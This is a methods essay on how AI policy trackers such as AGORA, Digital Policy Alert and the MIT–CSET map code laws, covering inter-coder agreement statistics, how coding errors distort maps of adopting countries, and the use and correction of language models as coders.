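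The codes also fit the provisions unevenly. Digital Policy Alert's description of South Korea's "design requirement" lists only ethics principles that the government may set and voluntary certification that it may promote. A map of countries with design requirements for AI would still group South Korea with the EU, whose AI Act obliges providers of high-risk systems to make them accurate and robust. The coders filed South Korea's disclosure duty under consumer protection, but they filed the guidance on how to meet it, covered in Digital Policy Alert's *Guideline on Artificial Intelligence Transparency Obligations*, as "data protection regulation" under data governance.

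AGORA has no single field for the policy instrument, and the closest equivalents are its codes for governance strategies and incentives. Any number of its 77 codes can apply to one document. Arnold, Schiff and colleagues (2024) define five of them in *Introducing the AI Governance and Regulatory Archive (AGORA)*, and at least two fit the Korean act. "Evaluation" covers "requiring, encouraging, etc." the systematic evaluation of AI systems, so it fits the act's certification scheme whether or not companies have to use it. "Harm to physical health/safety" fits because the act defines high-impact AI partly by its effect on human life and safety.

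It is harder to decide whether to apply the "Transportation" code, even though the act covers transport systems. Transport appears in the act's list of high-impact uses, which is part of the definitions. The Emerging Technology Observatory has annotators code each segment on its own, without applying the definitions of terms that appear in it, so a later provision on "high-impact AI" does not get the transport code for that phrase alone. Annotators must also ignore text with no practical effect, such as tables of contents and explanatory preambles. One careful annotator could apply the code to the definitions because they determine which companies have duties, while another could leave it off because definitions do not themselves require anyone to do anything.

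| | OECD | Digital Policy Alert | AGORA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit that gets a code | The whole initiative | Each type of regulatory change in a law | Usually each segment, then the document |
| Policy instrument for the Korean act | "Other" initiatives, programmes and projects | Design requirement; user/subject right; AI authority governance | Several yes/no codes for strategies and incentives |
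| Year a chart would probably show | 2026 | 2024, 2025 or 2026, depending on the event | 2025, the year of enactment |

Even matching the entries takes work, because each organisation translates the act's title differently. CSET calls it a "framework act", following official Korean guidelines, but notes that "basic act" is more literal. A researcher who merged the databases by English title could count one law as three. Matching by the law's number, 20676, is safer.

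Readers also disagree about what the act requires. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute reads it as requiring businesses to obtain certification before they offer high-impact AI, while the OECD's analyst and Digital Policy Alert's coders describe the certification as voluntary. These readers would choose different codes if compulsory and voluntary certification were coded separately, but they would all choose AGORA's broad "evaluation" code despite disagreeing about whether companies must obtain certification. Broad categories therefore raise coder agreement partly by leaving out the distinctions that are hardest to make.

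Laws and coding schemes also change. According to DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in South Korea*, an amendment promulgated two days before the act took effect renamed and enlarged the national AI committee and added a definition of training data. Codes based on the January 2025 text may no longer fit. Fritz and Giardini added "government access to data" to Digital Policy Alert's list of policy instruments in February 2025, so a rise in the use of that code after 2025 could come from the new category. *Handbook for the Mapping of AI Rules* (Fritz and Giardini, 2024) sets out the organisation's separate taxonomy of regulated entities and requirements for comparing AI rules in detail.

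### AGORA's reliability test

The Korean case involves different organisations with different aims. AGORA's developers tested the narrower question of whether people using the same codebook code a document the same way. Their annotators were mostly students at Georgetown and Purdue universities. The codebook can include a definition, keywords and an example of justifying text for each code. If an annotator and a validator cannot settle a disagreement, the project's leaders decide. Annotators swap roles between documents and can search earlier questions and answers.

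To test agreement, Arnold and colleagues chose 21 documents of various types and jurisdictions. Two annotator–validator pairs with no shared members each applied 77 yes/no codes to every document, which gave 1,617 pairs of decisions to compare. The published results are a Guilford's G of 91.4, ranging from 71.4 to 1 across codes, and a Gwet's AC1 of .83, ranging from .43 to 1. Arnold and colleagues describe this agreement as "variable but generally substantial."

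The test used documents already in the database, so it did not measure whether two people would agree on which documents to include. A single screener makes that decision, with advice from colleagues in difficult cases. The rule that a document must "directly and substantively" address AI leaves room for judgement. If one screener rejects a law that another would have accepted, every duty in that law is missing from the data, and comparing codes will not reveal the omission. Arnold and colleagues hoped to introduce double screening if they had the staff.

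They also measured agreement after validation, when each pair had settled its internal disagreements. This is the right comparison for finished records, but it doesn't measure how well two people reading alone would agree. AGORA publishes records as soon as screeners admit them and updates them later, so a researcher who does not filter the data will include codes that nobody has validated. Agreement also doesn't establish accuracy, because both pairs used the same codebook and the same record of past answers and could have made the same mistake.

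The 2024 figures describe an older method, in which annotators coded each document as a whole. Annotators now usually work segment by segment, and the Emerging Technology Observatory's *AGORA Dataset* (2026) had reached version 1.30.0 by June 2026. The 2024 sample was also small. Even if two pairs agree on a code in all 21 documents, the true rate of disagreement could be as high as 13 per cent. Tests of language models as coders can be smaller still. *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) uses codes from a model that its testers had compared with human experts on six documents.

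### Five ways to measure agreement

Suppose two coders apply one yes/no code to N documents. Both say yes to *a* documents, only coder 1 says yes to *b*, only coder 2 says yes to *c*, and both say no to *d*. *Percent agreement* is the share of documents on which they match:

Po = (a + d) / N

Coders would sometimes agree even if they guessed. Three of the common statistics correct for this with the same formula, (Po − Pe) / (1 − Pe), where Po is the observed agreement and Pe is the agreement expected from guessing, but they estimate Pe differently.

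- *Cohen's kappa* uses each coder's own rate of saying yes, p1 = (a + b) / N and p2 = (a + c) / N. Expected agreement is Pe = p1 × p2 + (1 − p1) × (1 − p2).
- *Guilford's G* assumes that a guessing coder picks yes or no with equal probability. Pe is therefore 1/2, and the formula reduces to G = 2Po − 1.
- *Gwet's AC1* averages the two coders' rates, π = (p1 + p2) / 2, and sets Pe = 2π(1 − π).

*Krippendorff's alpha* compares observed and expected disagreement instead. It equals 1 − Do / De, where Do = (b + c) / N is the observed disagreement and De = 2 × n1 × n0 / (n × (n − 1)) is the expected disagreement. Here n1 is the number of yes codes, n0 is the number of no codes, and n = 2N is the total number of codes from both coders.

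The table applies all five to 100 documents. The coders disagree on six documents in each column, but the code is rare in one column and common in the other.

| | Rare code | Common code |
|---|---|---|
| Both say yes (a) | 2 | 47 |
| Only coder 1 says yes (b) | 3 | 3 |
| Only coder 2 says yes (c) | 3 | 3 |
| Both say no (d) | 92 | 47 |
| Percent agreement | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.37 | 0.88 |
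| Krippendorff's alpha | 0.37 | 0.88 |
| Guilford's G | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Gwet's AC1 | 0.93 | 0.88 |

The four corrected statistics agree for the common code but range from 0.37 to 0.93 for the rare one. Each coder applies the rare code to 5 per cent of documents, so chance agreement under kappa is 0.05 × 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.905. The coders matched on 0.94 of the documents, which is 0.035 above chance out of a possible 0.095, so kappa is 0.37. Alpha is also 0.37, because the observed disagreement is 0.06 and the expected disagreement is 0.0955. Under AC1, chance agreement is only 2 × 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.095, so nearly all the matches count as agreement above chance and the result is 0.93.

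A coder who answered no for all 100 documents without opening them would match coder 2 on 95, more than coder 1 did by reading them. Percent agreement would be 0.95, G would be 0.90 and AC1 about 0.95, but kappa would be zero. This example supports using kappa because it measures whether coders can pick out the documents with the duty, and a map of adopting countries depends on that ability.

The case against kappa is that trained coders do not guess on every document. When both say that a budget act has no rule on autonomous vehicles, they probably know it, yet kappa treats most of those matches as luck. Kappa is also unreliable in small tests. If one pair applies a code to one document of 21 and the other pair never applies it, they agree on 20 documents but kappa is zero. If neither pair uses the code, kappa is undefined because the formula divides zero by zero. In May 2024, half of AGORA's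 documents had eight or fewer of the 77 codes, so many codes must have been this rare in the test. AGORA's developers therefore had good reason not to rely on kappa alone.

Alpha treats rare codes as kappa does, but it also works with more than two coders, missing codes and ordered scales, and it corrects for small samples. Klaus Krippendorff, who devised it, suggested a minimum of 0.80 for firm conclusions and 0.667 for tentative ones. *AIReg-Bench* (2025), a benchmark for AI models that assess legal compliance, used legal experts for a related task. After a training session on the EU AI Act, they scored excerpts from 1 to 5 for how likely each was to comply with a given article. Their alpha was 0.651, just below Krippendorff's lower level, and one excerpt about credit scoring received scores of 1, 5 and 5. Judging compliance is harder than noting that a law contains a duty, but the result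 indicates that training and legal expertise do not remove disagreement about what an AI law demands.

G is the simplest to interpret, because it depends only on percent agreement. Its weakness is that it assumes a guesser would say yes half the time, even to a code that fits one document in twenty. AC1 uses a more careful model, in which coders guess only on some documents and are sure about the rest. It estimates the share open to guessing as 4π(1 − π), or 19 per cent for the rare code, and assumes that half of those guesses match by luck. Its weakness is that it assumes coders are more certain about rare codes, when a rare code such as the transport code on the Korean act may still be difficult.

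No single statistic suits every purpose. *Positive agreement*, 2a / (2a + b + c), is a useful addition for a study of which countries have a duty. It leaves out the documents that both coders reject, and is 0.40 for the rare code and 0.94 for the common one. If a tracker publishes *a*, *b*, *c* and *d* for each code, readers can calculate any of these statistics.

### What AGORA's figures imply

AGORA's published results probably mislabel two agreement statistics, reporting percent agreement as "Guilford's G" and G as "AC1". For yes/no codes, AC1 can never be lower than G, because its chance-agreement term, Pe, never exceeds 1/2. Yet the reported G is 91.4 and the reported AC1 is .83. If 91.4 is percent agreement, then G is 2 × 0.914 − 1 = 0.83, which matches the reported AC1. The lowest figure, 71.4 per cent, is 15 of 21 documents and gives a G of 0.43, which matches the bottom of the range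 reported for AC1.

On that reading, the two pairs disagreed on 8.6 per cent of their decisions, or about 6.6 codes per document. That is a lot compared with the average of 10.2 codes that a document carried. If each pair applied about that many codes to the test documents, they would have shared about 6.9 codes per document, and each would have applied about 3.3, or a third of its total, that the other did not. Over all decisions, kappa would be about 0.63 and AC1 about 0.89. These estimates assume that the test documents resembled the rest of the database. If they were longer and carried more codes, the pairs would have shared a larger proportion of them.

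The codes with the lowest agreement need the most caution. With agreement on 15 of 21 documents, a 95 per cent confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 50 to 86 per cent. Arnold and colleagues report the range across codes but not each code's score, so readers cannot tell whether the weakest code concerns, say, evaluation or transport.

### How coding errors distort a map of adopters

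Agreement statistics compare coders with each other, but working out how errors affect a finding requires the coders' error rates against the truth. *Sensitivity* is the share of real cases that coders record, and *specificity* is the share of non-cases that they correctly leave out. Suppose 10 of 100 countries really have a certain duty, and coding has 90 per cent sensitivity and 95 per cent specificity. On average, coders would record 9 of the 10 real adopters and 4.5 of the 90 other countries. A third of the 13.5 adopters in the database would then be false.

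If two such coders made their errors independently, they would agree on about 90 per cent of countries, close to the 91.4 per cent in AGORA's test. Their AC1 would be about 0.86 and their kappa about 0.56. Coders can therefore agree this often even when a third of the countries they list as adopters are wrongly classified.

The damage depends on how common the duty is.

| Real adopters per 100 countries | Recorded adopters | Share of recorded adopters that are false |
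|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6.7 | 73% |
| 10 | 13.5 | 33% |
| 50 | 47.5 | 5% |

The record is therefore least accurate at the start of a policy's spread, when researchers most want to know which countries adopted it first. It also understates growth. In the table, real adoption rises 25-fold, from 2 countries to 50, but recorded adoption rises only about sevenfold.

Coding errors also distort adoption dates, because studies of timing usually date a country's adoption to the first year in which its record shows the duty. Suppose coders read one new document from every country each year, with an independent 5 per cent chance each time of recording a duty that isn't there. After five years, about 23 per cent of the countries without the duty, or 20 of 90, will have a false adoption date. These dates are scattered over the period, so on a chart they look like gradual diffusion. A study of first adoptions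 treats these countries as having already adopted, so it ignores any real adoption that comes later. If coders miss a real duty, the country appears to adopt later than it did, when they read another document on the same subject.

Errors can also make the estimated effect of outside influence too small. If 50 of the countries trade heavily with the EU and 8 of them have the duty, compared with 2 of the other 50, the real rates are 16 and 4 per cent, a ratio of four to one. With the error rates above, which are the same in both groups, the recorded rates are 18.6 and 8.4 per cent, a ratio of 2.2 to one.

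Unequal errors can create a false association. Suppose instead that 10 per cent of each group has the duty, but coders wrongly record it more often for the EU's trading partners because those countries' laws borrow EU terms such as "provider" and "high-risk". With specificity of 95 per cent for the partners and 99 per cent for the rest, the recorded rates are 13.5 and 9.9 per cent. A researcher with enough data would find a Brussels effect that does not exist. This could happen in practice, because laws can share EU vocabulary and differ in substance, as Baker McKenzie found with Vietnam's.

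If the error rates are known, a researcher can correct the total:

real share = (recorded share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

In the first example this gives (0.135 + 0.95 − 1) / 0.85 = 0.10, the true share. The formula recovers how many countries have the duty but not which ones, so it cannot correct an adoption date. It also needs error rates, which a test like AGORA's does not supply because the pairs of coders compared their codes with each other, not with a settled reading of each law. A cheaper remedy is to have a lawyer reread every entry coded yes, which for a rare duty means about 14 countries out of 100. This would remove most of the false adopters but would not find the missed one. Expert verification, used in a comparison of AI duties in twenty jurisdictions, serves the same purpose.

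### Party manifestos and climate policy

Political scientists have argued over these problems in a much older database, the Comparative Manifesto Project. It divides parties' election manifestos into short statements and assigns each to one of 56 policy categories. Researchers add up the categories to place parties on a left–right scale. Nearly every manifesto had a single coder. In *Coder Reliability and Misclassification in the Human Coding of Party Manifestos*, Mikhaylov, Laver and Benoit (2012) compared trained coders' classifications of sample texts with one another and with the project's master coding. Agreement was well below the usual standards. They concluded that misclassification was a serious problem throughout the data, including in the left–right scale, and recommended a much simpler set of categories.

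Defenders of the manifesto data answered that better training improves agreement, and that errors partly cancel when researchers combine hundreds of statements into one score for a party. The second argument has some force for manifestos but much less for AI laws, because a yes on a single provision can decide whether a country counts as an adopter, with no other answers to offset a mistake. AGORA's procedure is stronger than the manifesto project's in one respect, since a second person reviews each document. But Mikhaylov, Laver and Benoit compared coders with a master text, which let them estimate which categories coders confused. A similar study of AI trackers could test whether coders regularly confuse neighbouring categories, such as Digital Policy Alert's consumer rights and data protection.

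Climate researchers also have to judge how strict a policy is, which they can't do by merging lists of policy types. Climate Policy Radar's *Global Stocktake Explorer* adapts the taxonomies of two climate databases and uses four broad categories: economic, regulatory, information and education, and governance. Carbon taxes of one euro and one hundred euros a tonne would both be classed as economic.

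The OECD's Environmental Policy Stringency index limits disagreement between coders by scoring each type of policy from 0 to 6, mostly from published quantities such as a tax rate or the pollution limit for a power plant. Two people who look up the same tax rate will nearly always give the same score. The index's designers instead have to judge where to set the cutoffs between scores and how much each policy counts in the total. *Toward a Comparative Measure of Climate Policy Output* (Schaffrin, Sewerin and Seubert, 2015) requires more interpretation from coders because it scores policies on features such as their objectives, scope, budget and monitoring, so that a weak programme counts less than a strong one.

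AI laws contain few quantities that coders can look up, since duties such as providing human oversight have no unit, and even a fine can be hard to score. The Korean act sets fines for companies that fail to tell users they are dealing with AI. But Digital Today, a Korean news site, reported that the ministry planned a guidance period of at least a year before imposing them, and would investigate only exceptional cases such as deaths or human rights violations. Two coders could agree that the fine exists and still give the law very different scores for strictness.

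## Language models as coders of AI policy

A lawyer can reread every positive code for one rare duty in 100 countries, but not every positive code in a whole tracker. Reading Digital Policy Alert's 16,000 policy changes once, at an hour each, would take one person about nine working years and require knowledge of Korean, Vietnamese, Arabic and many other languages. The Government Analysis Function's *Regulatory Language Processor* describes a similar problem in Britain, where no central body classified regulatory documents, partly because of the cost. The project used a language model to tag the documents for a single searchable database.

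Coding laws with a language model costs much less than hiring a team of lawyers. Haman (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Replace Human Coders?*, found that several good models could code 50,000 social media posts for a few dollars, though laws cost more to code because they are far longer. Language is a harder problem than cost. Haman cites research in which models performed poorly in languages with little digital text, and these may be the languages for which a tracker has the most trouble finding human coders.

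### How a coding pipeline works

Most pipelines first cut each document into segments, often by article. For each segment, a program sends the model the text, the codebook's definition of a category and the permitted answers. The model returns a score, sometimes with the passage that supports it. The program then combines the segment scores into a document score, and people check some or all of the results. A comparison of AI duties in twenty jurisdictions also used models to extract provisions, which experts then checked.

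The prompt serves as the codebook and replaces much of a coder's training. The MIT AI Risk Initiative uses a three-point scale, which Hung and colleagues set out in full. A document scores 1 for a given risk if it never mentions that risk, 2 if it mentions it briefly without specific measures, and 3 if it describes clear measures, typically in a paragraph or more.

Cutting a law into segments makes it easier to trace each code to a passage, but it also gives the model more chances to make an error. Suppose a model wrongly finds a disclosure duty in 1 per cent of the segments that have none, and a document counts as having the duty if any segment does. If the errors were independent, a law with 100 segments and no disclosure duty would have a 63 per cent chance of being wrongly coded as having one, while a law with five segments would have a 5 per cent chance. Long laws would appear to contain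 more kinds of duty than short ones even if they did not.

The amount of human checking varies widely. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Unmitigated?*, searched 539 documents from 200 large companies for keywords and had a model code each matching passage for 24 AI risks. People then reviewed all 4,800 combinations of company and risk. Reviewing only a sample saves most of that work but leaves errors outside the sample uncorrected.

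### The MIT–CSET map

The largest attempt to code AI policy with a language model uses AGORA, the human-coded archive described in the previous section. For *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape*, Mylius, Slattery and colleagues (2025) worked with CSET to classify AGORA's documents by the risks, industries and actors they cover. According to CSET, they first compared five language models with six human reviewers on six documents and chose Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, which then classified more than 950 documents. The MIT AI Risk Repository's *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape* (April 2026) extended the map to more than 1,000 documents and added categories such as legislative status and the stage of an AI system's life cycle.

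CSET's announcement names the chosen model but gives no agreement figure. Hung and colleagues describe Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the best performer in a test that also compared costs. The test used six documents, which is enough to reject a poor model but too few to test each category. A model that miscoded one document in five on a particular risk would still have about a 26 per cent chance of coding all six correctly. All six came from US jurisdictions, so the test could not measure performance on documents from other countries, such as a Vietnamese decree.

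The model misapplied one category in the MIT scheme, "governance failure", which is the risk that institutions and rules for controlling AI will prove inadequate. It tended to give this code to laws that attempt governance, such as one that sets up an AI safety office, even if they did not discuss how governance might fail. MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Risk Domains* warns that readers therefore cannot use the finding that governance failure is among the most covered risks.

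The written rule for the category is meant to prevent this mistake. In the rubric that Hung and colleagues reproduce, a description of governance structures does not count unless the document explains how they might fail. Yet 267 of the 684 US federal documents they analysed (39 per cent) carry the governance failure code, more than for any other risk except attacks on AI systems. The total does not show how many of the 267 are mistakes. An MIT AI Risk Initiative dashboard from 2026 again lists governance failure among the most covered risks, this time without the specific warning.

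The problem extends beyond one category. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Technical Scope* reports that the model also tends to record coverage too readily when a document uses governance language, and recommends treating the scores as broad patterns. The initiative's *MIT AI Governance Map*, based on AGORA as of 23 March 2026, reports that a systematic validation study is still under way and that staff are using spot-checks to find misclassifications in the meantime.

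Even perfect coding would not describe AI policy worldwide, because most of the documents are American and in English, and many are federal proposals. Hung and colleagues avoid part of this problem by studying only federal documents and presenting their results as a measure of attention. A bill that never passed can be evidence that its sponsors worried about AI fraud, but not that the United States regulates it.

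### How closely models and people agree

Tests on other texts give better evidence than the six-document pilot. Saeri and colleagues applied the same 24 risk categories to their company documents. In a random check, kappa between the model and human coders ranged from 0.64 to 0.88, compared with 0.43 to 0.72 between the human coders. The model agreed with the human coders at least as well as they agreed with one another. Company reports are easier to code than statutes in one respect, because a company's statement that it recognises a risk does not depend on definitions elsewhere in the text.

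Legal judgement is closer to what a tracker needs. *AIReg-Bench* compared ten models' compliance scores, on a scale of 1 to 5, with those of the median legal expert. Weighted kappa ranged from 0.62 for OpenAI's o3 mini to 0.86 for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The weighting penalises a disagreement by the square of its size, so a score of 1 against 5 counts sixteen times as much as a score of 1 against 2. These figures are therefore not comparable with the ordinary kappas for company documents. Still, a researcher who picked the cheapest of the ten models could have got a much worse coder than one who picked the best. Newer models have since replaced most of the ten.

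The broadest comparison comes from political science. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026) took one yes/no classification task from each of 14 published studies and drew 100 random texts for each task. Thirteen language models, the three researchers and 165 crowd workers coded the texts with the same written instructions. The researchers, all doctoral students in political science, did not discuss difficult cases, because the models could not have taken part.

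Recent models agreed with the researchers about as often as the researchers agreed with one another. Only one older, weaker model did clearly worse, and crowd workers agreed with the researchers much less than the models did. The models also tended to disagree with one another about the same texts that people disagreed about. When Nakamura and colleagues clarified a vague codebook, agreement rose both among the researchers and between the researchers and the models. They conclude that much of the disagreement comes from ambiguous texts and rules, and that researchers should not automatically prefer a human label when a model's label differs.

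This is a strong argument against treating human codes as the truth, and it fits the Korean law, where careful readers disagreed about whether certification was compulsory. But it does not explain every error. The MIT rubric for governance failure is clear, and the project's own staff judged that the model had misread the category. Nakamura and colleagues also wrote most of their codebooks from the descriptions in the published articles, though they reached the same main findings when they repeated the test with the more detailed original codebooks for three studies.

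Model codes and human codes can lead to different conclusions even when their agreement rates are similar, because two coders who are each right 90 per cent of the time may make their mistakes on different kinds of document. Haman cites an audit in which ordinary choices of model and prompt changed the results of later analysis, and a study of interviews in which a model's coding errors varied with the characteristics of the people interviewed. In a tracker, a model that overcodes laws written in EU vocabulary could create the same false Brussels effect as a human coder who does so.

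### Similarity scores depend on the model

Models can also compare two documents directly and score their similarity, which may be a quick way to measure convergence. An experiment published in April 2026 tested this on ten public AI safety policy documents. For each pair, five models extracted passages relevant to a fixed list of safety activities, wrote a short comparison for each activity and gave a similarity score.

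The choice of model changed the scores substantially, and the models disagreed sharply on some pairs of documents. Three human experts scored only two of the 45 possible pairs among the ten documents. They agreed closely with one another, but the models' scores differed from theirs. At least for those two pairs, the models were not merely reproducing a disagreement among experts.

A claim that Vietnam's law is 80 per cent similar to the EU's therefore means little without the model and prompt that produced the figure. A ranking is more informative if every model gives the same order, for example by scoring Vietnam's law as closer to the EU's than Japan's is. Differences between models may also reflect how much weight each gives to particular subjects. Tech Policy Press' *When Federal Agencies Pick AI Vendors, They Are Buying Different Policy Interpretations* reports a study of 91 model policies,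 later extended to 883 other AI governance documents, in which models given the same task put different weight on subjects such as civil rights, antitrust and economic resilience. The study did not isolate the cause, which could be training data, product design or ordinary variation between runs.

### Why a majority vote leaves shared errors in place

One response to unreliable models is to use several and take the most common answer. In *Wisdom of the AI Crowd (AI-CROWD) for Ground Truth Approximation*, de-Marcos, Goyanes and Domínguez-Díaz (2026) did this with eleven models on four standard test sets, covering news, film reviews, encyclopedia entries and scientific citations. On the encyclopedia set, the majority answer reached an F1 score of 0.987, where 1 means a perfect match with the human labels. The citations, which require more interpretation, were harder to label.

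Voting works when models make different mistakes. If five models each miscode 10 per cent of documents and their errors are independent, the majority is wrong on under 1 per cent of documents, because at least three models must miscode the same one. But if every model miscodes the same 8 per cent of documents, perhaps because they all contain the phrase "risk management", the models share most of their errors, even though each still has a total error rate of 10 per cent.

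| Coder | Error rate if errors are independent | Error rate if most errors are shared |
|---|---|---|
| One model | 10% | 10% |
| Majority of 5 | 0.9% | 8% |
| Majority of 11 | 0.03% | 8% |

Adding more models cannot reduce the values in the last column below 8 per cent. Shared errors are likely because developers train models on much of the same public text and every model in the vote gets the same prompt. De-Marcos and colleagues therefore recommend using models from different developers, and they do not treat agreement as proof of a valid answer. Their method also scores each model by how often it matches the majority, so if ten models misread "governance failure" and one reads it correctly, the correct model gets the lowest score.

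Using a unanimous vote as the standard of accuracy also leaves out the cases that divide models, which are often the ones a tracker most needs help with. Haman built a test of 1,000 artificial posts, kept only those on which three leading models agreed, and then checked the labels by hand. The best cheap models matched these labels 97 to 99 per cent of the time, but this result does not cover posts on which the three models disagreed.

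### When the model changes

A tracker can replace its language model overnight, whereas a human team changes gradually. Commercial providers also update and withdraw models, as Haman notes, so the same instructions may give different codes a year later. Suppose 5 per cent of laws contain a certain duty every year. An older model with 90 per cent sensitivity and 95 per cent specificity records it in 9.3 per cent of laws. A better model with 95 per cent sensitivity and 99 per cent specificity records it in 5.7 per cent. If the tracker switches from the older model to the better one between 2025 and 2026, its chart shows the duty falling by more than a third, even though the true share is still 5 per cent.

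The MIT map has had a break of this kind. According to a newsletter summary by learnbydoingwithsteven, the April 2026 update to *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape* replaced a five-point scale with the three-point one and revised the prompts to reduce overconfident scoring. In the 2025 results, the most covered risks were governance failure, security and transparency, in that order. The 2026 dashboard ranks security first and transparency fifth. The collection grew only from about 950 to 1,000 documents, so the new scale and prompts probably explain more of the change than new laws do.

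The remedy is to recode the whole archive whenever the model, prompt or scale changes, and to keep the old codes so that others can reproduce earlier findings. If that is too expensive, a tracker can code one year of the archive with both the old and new versions and publish the difference. With an open-weight model, researchers can at least download and store the model and run the same version again.

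### Correcting machine codes with a human sample

Researchers can use a model's codes without assuming they are accurate if people also code a random sample of the documents. Two methods from 2023 do this. *Prediction-powered inference*, introduced by Angelopoulos and colleagues, measures the model's average error on the sample and subtracts it from the model's result for the full collection. *Design-based supervised learning*, by Egami and colleagues, makes this correction document by document, so researchers can use the corrected codes in a regression. The two methods give the same answer for a simple percentage.

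In an invented example, a tracker holds 10,000 laws, half of them from countries that trade heavily with the EU. A model codes whether each law includes a disclosure duty. Lawyers then read 100 laws drawn at random from each half without seeing the model's codes.

| | EU trading partners | Other countries | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's yes codes, all 10,000 laws | 40% | 20% | 30% |
| Model's yes codes, sampled laws | 42% | 24% | 33% |
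| Lawyers' yes codes, sampled laws | 24% | 24% | 24% |
| Correction (lawyers minus model) | −18 points | 0 | −9 points |
| Corrected share | 22% | 20% | 21% |

The duty appears twice as common among the EU's trading partners in the model's codes, a 20-point gap that a researcher might report as a Brussels effect. After correction the gap is 2 points. If the model wrongly coded 19 of the sampled partner laws as yes and one as no, and made one error of each kind in the other group, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the gap runs from about −6 to 10 points. This excludes a 20-point gap, but the sample is too small to exclude a modest real one.

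The model's codes make the estimate more precise, even though many of them are wrong. The corrected overall share of 21 per cent has a margin of error of about 4 points, compared with 6 points for the lawyers' sample alone. To match that precision without the model, the lawyers would have to read about 390 laws instead of 200. This reduction in reading grows as the model improves and disappears if its codes are unrelated to the lawyers'.

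For the regression version, each law gets a corrected code:

corrected code = model code + (R / π) × (human code − model code)

R is 1 if a lawyer read the law and 0 if not, and π is the probability that the law entered the sample, here 100 / 5,000 = 0.02. A law that no lawyer read keeps its model code. A law that the model coded 1 and the lawyer coded 0 becomes 1 − 50 = −49, because it represents 50 laws in its half of the collection. Among the trading partners, subtracting 18 × 50 from the model's 2,000 yes codes leaves 1,100, or 22 per cent of the 5,000 laws. The individual values make no sense as codes, but their averages are right, and a regression that uses them as the outcome gives the right results in large samples.

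The correction depends on selecting laws at random with known probabilities. If lawyers read only the laws that look doubtful, they will find a higher error rate than in the whole collection, and the correction will be too large. They can still read more of the doubtful laws if they record the higher probability and give every law some chance of selection. They also have to code the laws without seeing the model's answers. Haman cites an experiment in which annotators who saw a model's suggestions shifted their own labels, which can make the model look better than it is.

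Like the formula for known error rates, the correction cannot fix individual records or adoption dates. Measuring a rare duty also requires a large sample, because if 2 per cent of laws contain it, a random sample of 200 will include only about four of them. The method assumes that every law has one correct code. Nakamura and colleagues object that some texts have several defensible readings. They propose using disagreement between models to estimate how many cases are ambiguous, and reporting the result as a range. In a simple version, if all models find a duty in 20 per cent of laws and disagree on another 6 per cent, the share lies between 20 and 26 per cent, provided that the models have not made the same mistake on laws where they agree.

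## Comparing duties across countries

Lawyers can correct a count of disclosure duties by rereading a sample of the laws, but two countries with such a duty may still differ in whom it binds and whether anyone can enforce it. Showing that AI rules are converging therefore requires comparing individual provisions. Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026) did this for twenty jurisdictions, including the EU, in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*. They define AI middle powers as jurisdictions that host no developer of the most advanced models but influence how others use and regulate them. This definition excludes the United States and China, and the sample also omits Vietnam and Kazakhstan.

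The team studied rules on general-purpose AI, meaning models that can perform many kinds of task, such as those behind chatbots. It looked for provisions in four areas:

- *systemic risk assessment*: duties to assess risks that could seriously harm a whole sector or society
- *evaluation and verification*: duties to test AI or to check claims about it
- *prohibitions*: bans on uses, capabilities or outcomes, along with duties to monitor for breaches
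- *serious incident reporting*: duties to notify someone after a serious harm has occurred

### From a search to a dataset

Five researchers searched official gazettes, statute databases and regulators' websites between 8 June and 30 July 2026, using the same search terms in the language of each source. A document qualified if it defined general-purpose AI or a subtype such as generative AI, or if it had provisions in one of the four areas that responded to risks specific to general-purpose AI. Provisions on losing control of an AI system, or on AI that helps people build chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, always counted as responding to such risks. Bills and national strategies could qualify, but companies' voluntary commitments, court rulings, defence documents and expired texts could not.

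The search found 101 documents containing 382 provisions. Researchers copied each provision word for word, in the original language and in English, and coded features such as who bears the duty, how strong the wording is and whether the document is binding. The team has published its lists of documents, definitions and public bodies, but readers who want to check the codes against the text must request the provision records.

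Schwab and colleagues recorded a *confirmed absence* where most trackers leave a blank. A researcher had to search every type of source for a jurisdiction and find no provision in the area, and an outside expert who received the results had to know of no further document. If the search was incomplete, they coded the area as "coverage uncertain". South Africa has confirmed absences in all four areas. Its one candidate, a draft national AI policy, did not count because the government withdrew it in April 2026.

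A confirmed absence of a law is only as reliable as the search for it. The team lacked strong reading skills in Arabic, German, Hebrew and Korean, and relied on machine translation with further checks. Of the 80 combinations of jurisdiction and area, 20 are empty if EU law is not counted for France and Germany. Seven of the 20 are in Germany, Israel, Switzerland and the United Arab Emirates (UAE), where some or all official documents are in these languages. Expert review makes a missed law less likely, though an expert who reads a finished report may not notice an omission.

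Whether the dataset records a duty as absent also depends on which documents are in scope. The Council of Europe's treaty on AI was out of scope because it covers AI in general, so a country could sign it and still have an absence recorded in every area. The dataset has 205 confirmed absences but only 80 possible combinations of jurisdiction and area, so many absences probably mean that a single document lacks a duty. There are 78 absences for incident reporting, for example, but only 10 of the 20 jurisdictions have no reporting duty of their own.

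### One researcher per jurisdiction

Schwab and colleagues report no blind double coding and no coder agreement score. Experts checked the findings for every jurisdiction, in interviews for Canada, Chile and Japan and in writing for the other seventeen, but they reviewed coded reports and did not code the documents independently. A second researcher checked a record only if it was flagged as low-confidence, and no record had that flag at publication.

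This gap matters more than usual because only one researcher coded each jurisdiction. If one researcher codes "should consider testing" as an evaluation duty and another does not, the first researcher's countries will appear more active even if the laws are the same. Without overlap between researchers, readers cannot separate differences between countries from differences between coders. Having a second person code a random fifth of the documents blind would have shown how much the coders disagreed.

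Anthropic's Claude Opus helped to extract 471 of the 587 records, and a researcher checked every field against the source. This check can remove obvious errors, but researchers who saw the model's suggestions before settling the codes may let some of its biases through.

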